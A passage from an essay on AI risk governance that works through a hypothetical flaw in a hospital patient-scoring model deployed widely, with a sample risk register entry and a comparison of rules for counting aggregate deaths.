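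*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm and attaching safety measures to each category. If expected harm alone decided the category, the insulin model would be in the same one with or without the shared flaw. The paper also describes grids that rate likelihood and severity separately, which could distinguish the two cases if the million deaths counted as one harm.

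Caputo and colleagues recognise that limiting the risk from each system doesn't limit the risk society accepts "from all companies collectively". If the limit is ten expected deaths a year per system, and 20 companies each release a system at that limit, the total is 200 expected deaths a year. They call for standard methods that would let governments combine companies' assessments, but they don't propose a limit on the total.

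Company frameworks rarely contain numbers that could be added up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance fully in numbers. That framework defines severe harm as death or injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The quoted definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so 1,000 deaths and 2,000 serious injuries from the hospital flaw might qualify. But the framework attaches no probability to that level of harm, and its thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, so the flaw would probably never be assessed.

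### A sample register entry

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* recommends that a risk register include the scope of each assessment, its assumptions, how the assessors identified the risk, and a dated history of changes. The entry below applies this to the hospital model when the developer suspects the flaw but hasn't confirmed it. The numbers continue the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry |
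|---|---|
| Shared component | Patient-scoring model, all versions released this year |
| Suspected flaw | Scores are too low for infected patients whose heart drugs slow the pulse |
| Deployments | 1,000 hospitals, with one million patients a year |
| Type of link | Single point of failure |
| Trigger | Separate for each patient |
| Chance that the flaw exists | 10%, based on the developer's review of test data |
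| Expected harm over the next year | 100 deaths if nobody responds |
| Spread | 90% chance of no deaths and 10% chance of about 1,000; standard deviation about 300 |
| Expected yearly total if the flaw has killed one patient | About 1,000 deaths |
| Time to correct | About 28 days: 18 to collect five linked reports and 10 to replace the model |
| Deaths before correction, if the flaw exists | About 77 |
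| Who can correct it | The developer |

The types of link come from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which distinguishes single points of failure, correlation (an outside event harms otherwise independent deployments) and systemic risk (AI agents harm each other through their interactions). The trigger needs its own field. Leung and colleagues describe a fault in a foundation model as reaching every company that uses it at once, with no outside trigger. That is true of an outage, but the slow-pulse flaw can be present in every hospital for months before it kills anyone in a particular one.

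The entry should also show the result under each counting rule. Suppose the developer's other products cause 200 deaths a year, and 5,000 patients a year die after staff miss an infection for ordinary reasons. The scores below use an exponent of 1.2 and assume that nobody corrects the flaw during the year:

| What counts as one event | What the flaw adds to the expected score | More than 50 deaths in one event? |
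|---|---|---|
| Each death, or each hospital's yearly deaths | 100 | No |
| All deaths from the flaw | about 400 | Yes, if the flaw exists |
| All deaths from the developer's products in a year | about 440 | Yes, even without the flaw |
| All deaths from missed infections in a year | about 670 | Yes, even without the flaw |

The flaw kills the same number of people in each row of the table, but its score rises down the table because of the unrelated deaths in each total. An assessor who uses yearly totals can avoid this by adding deaths linearly.

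The time to correct matters more in this example than the counting rule. If the reports are linked and the repair takes ten days, the expected toll falls from 100 deaths to about 8, and the score for the flaw as one event falls from about 400 to less than 20. The counting rule changes the score only by a factor of four, although with an exponent of 2 it could easily matter more than a quick repair.

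The developer would have to update the expected harm and the spread as evidence came in. Keeping the earlier versions of the entry would let a regulator check what the developer knew and when.

Each hospital could keep a shorter entry with its model version, alert settings, the number of patients on the relevant drugs and a reference to the developer's entry. If the developer had to withdraw the model, health officials could use those references to see which hospitals would need extra nurses on the same day.
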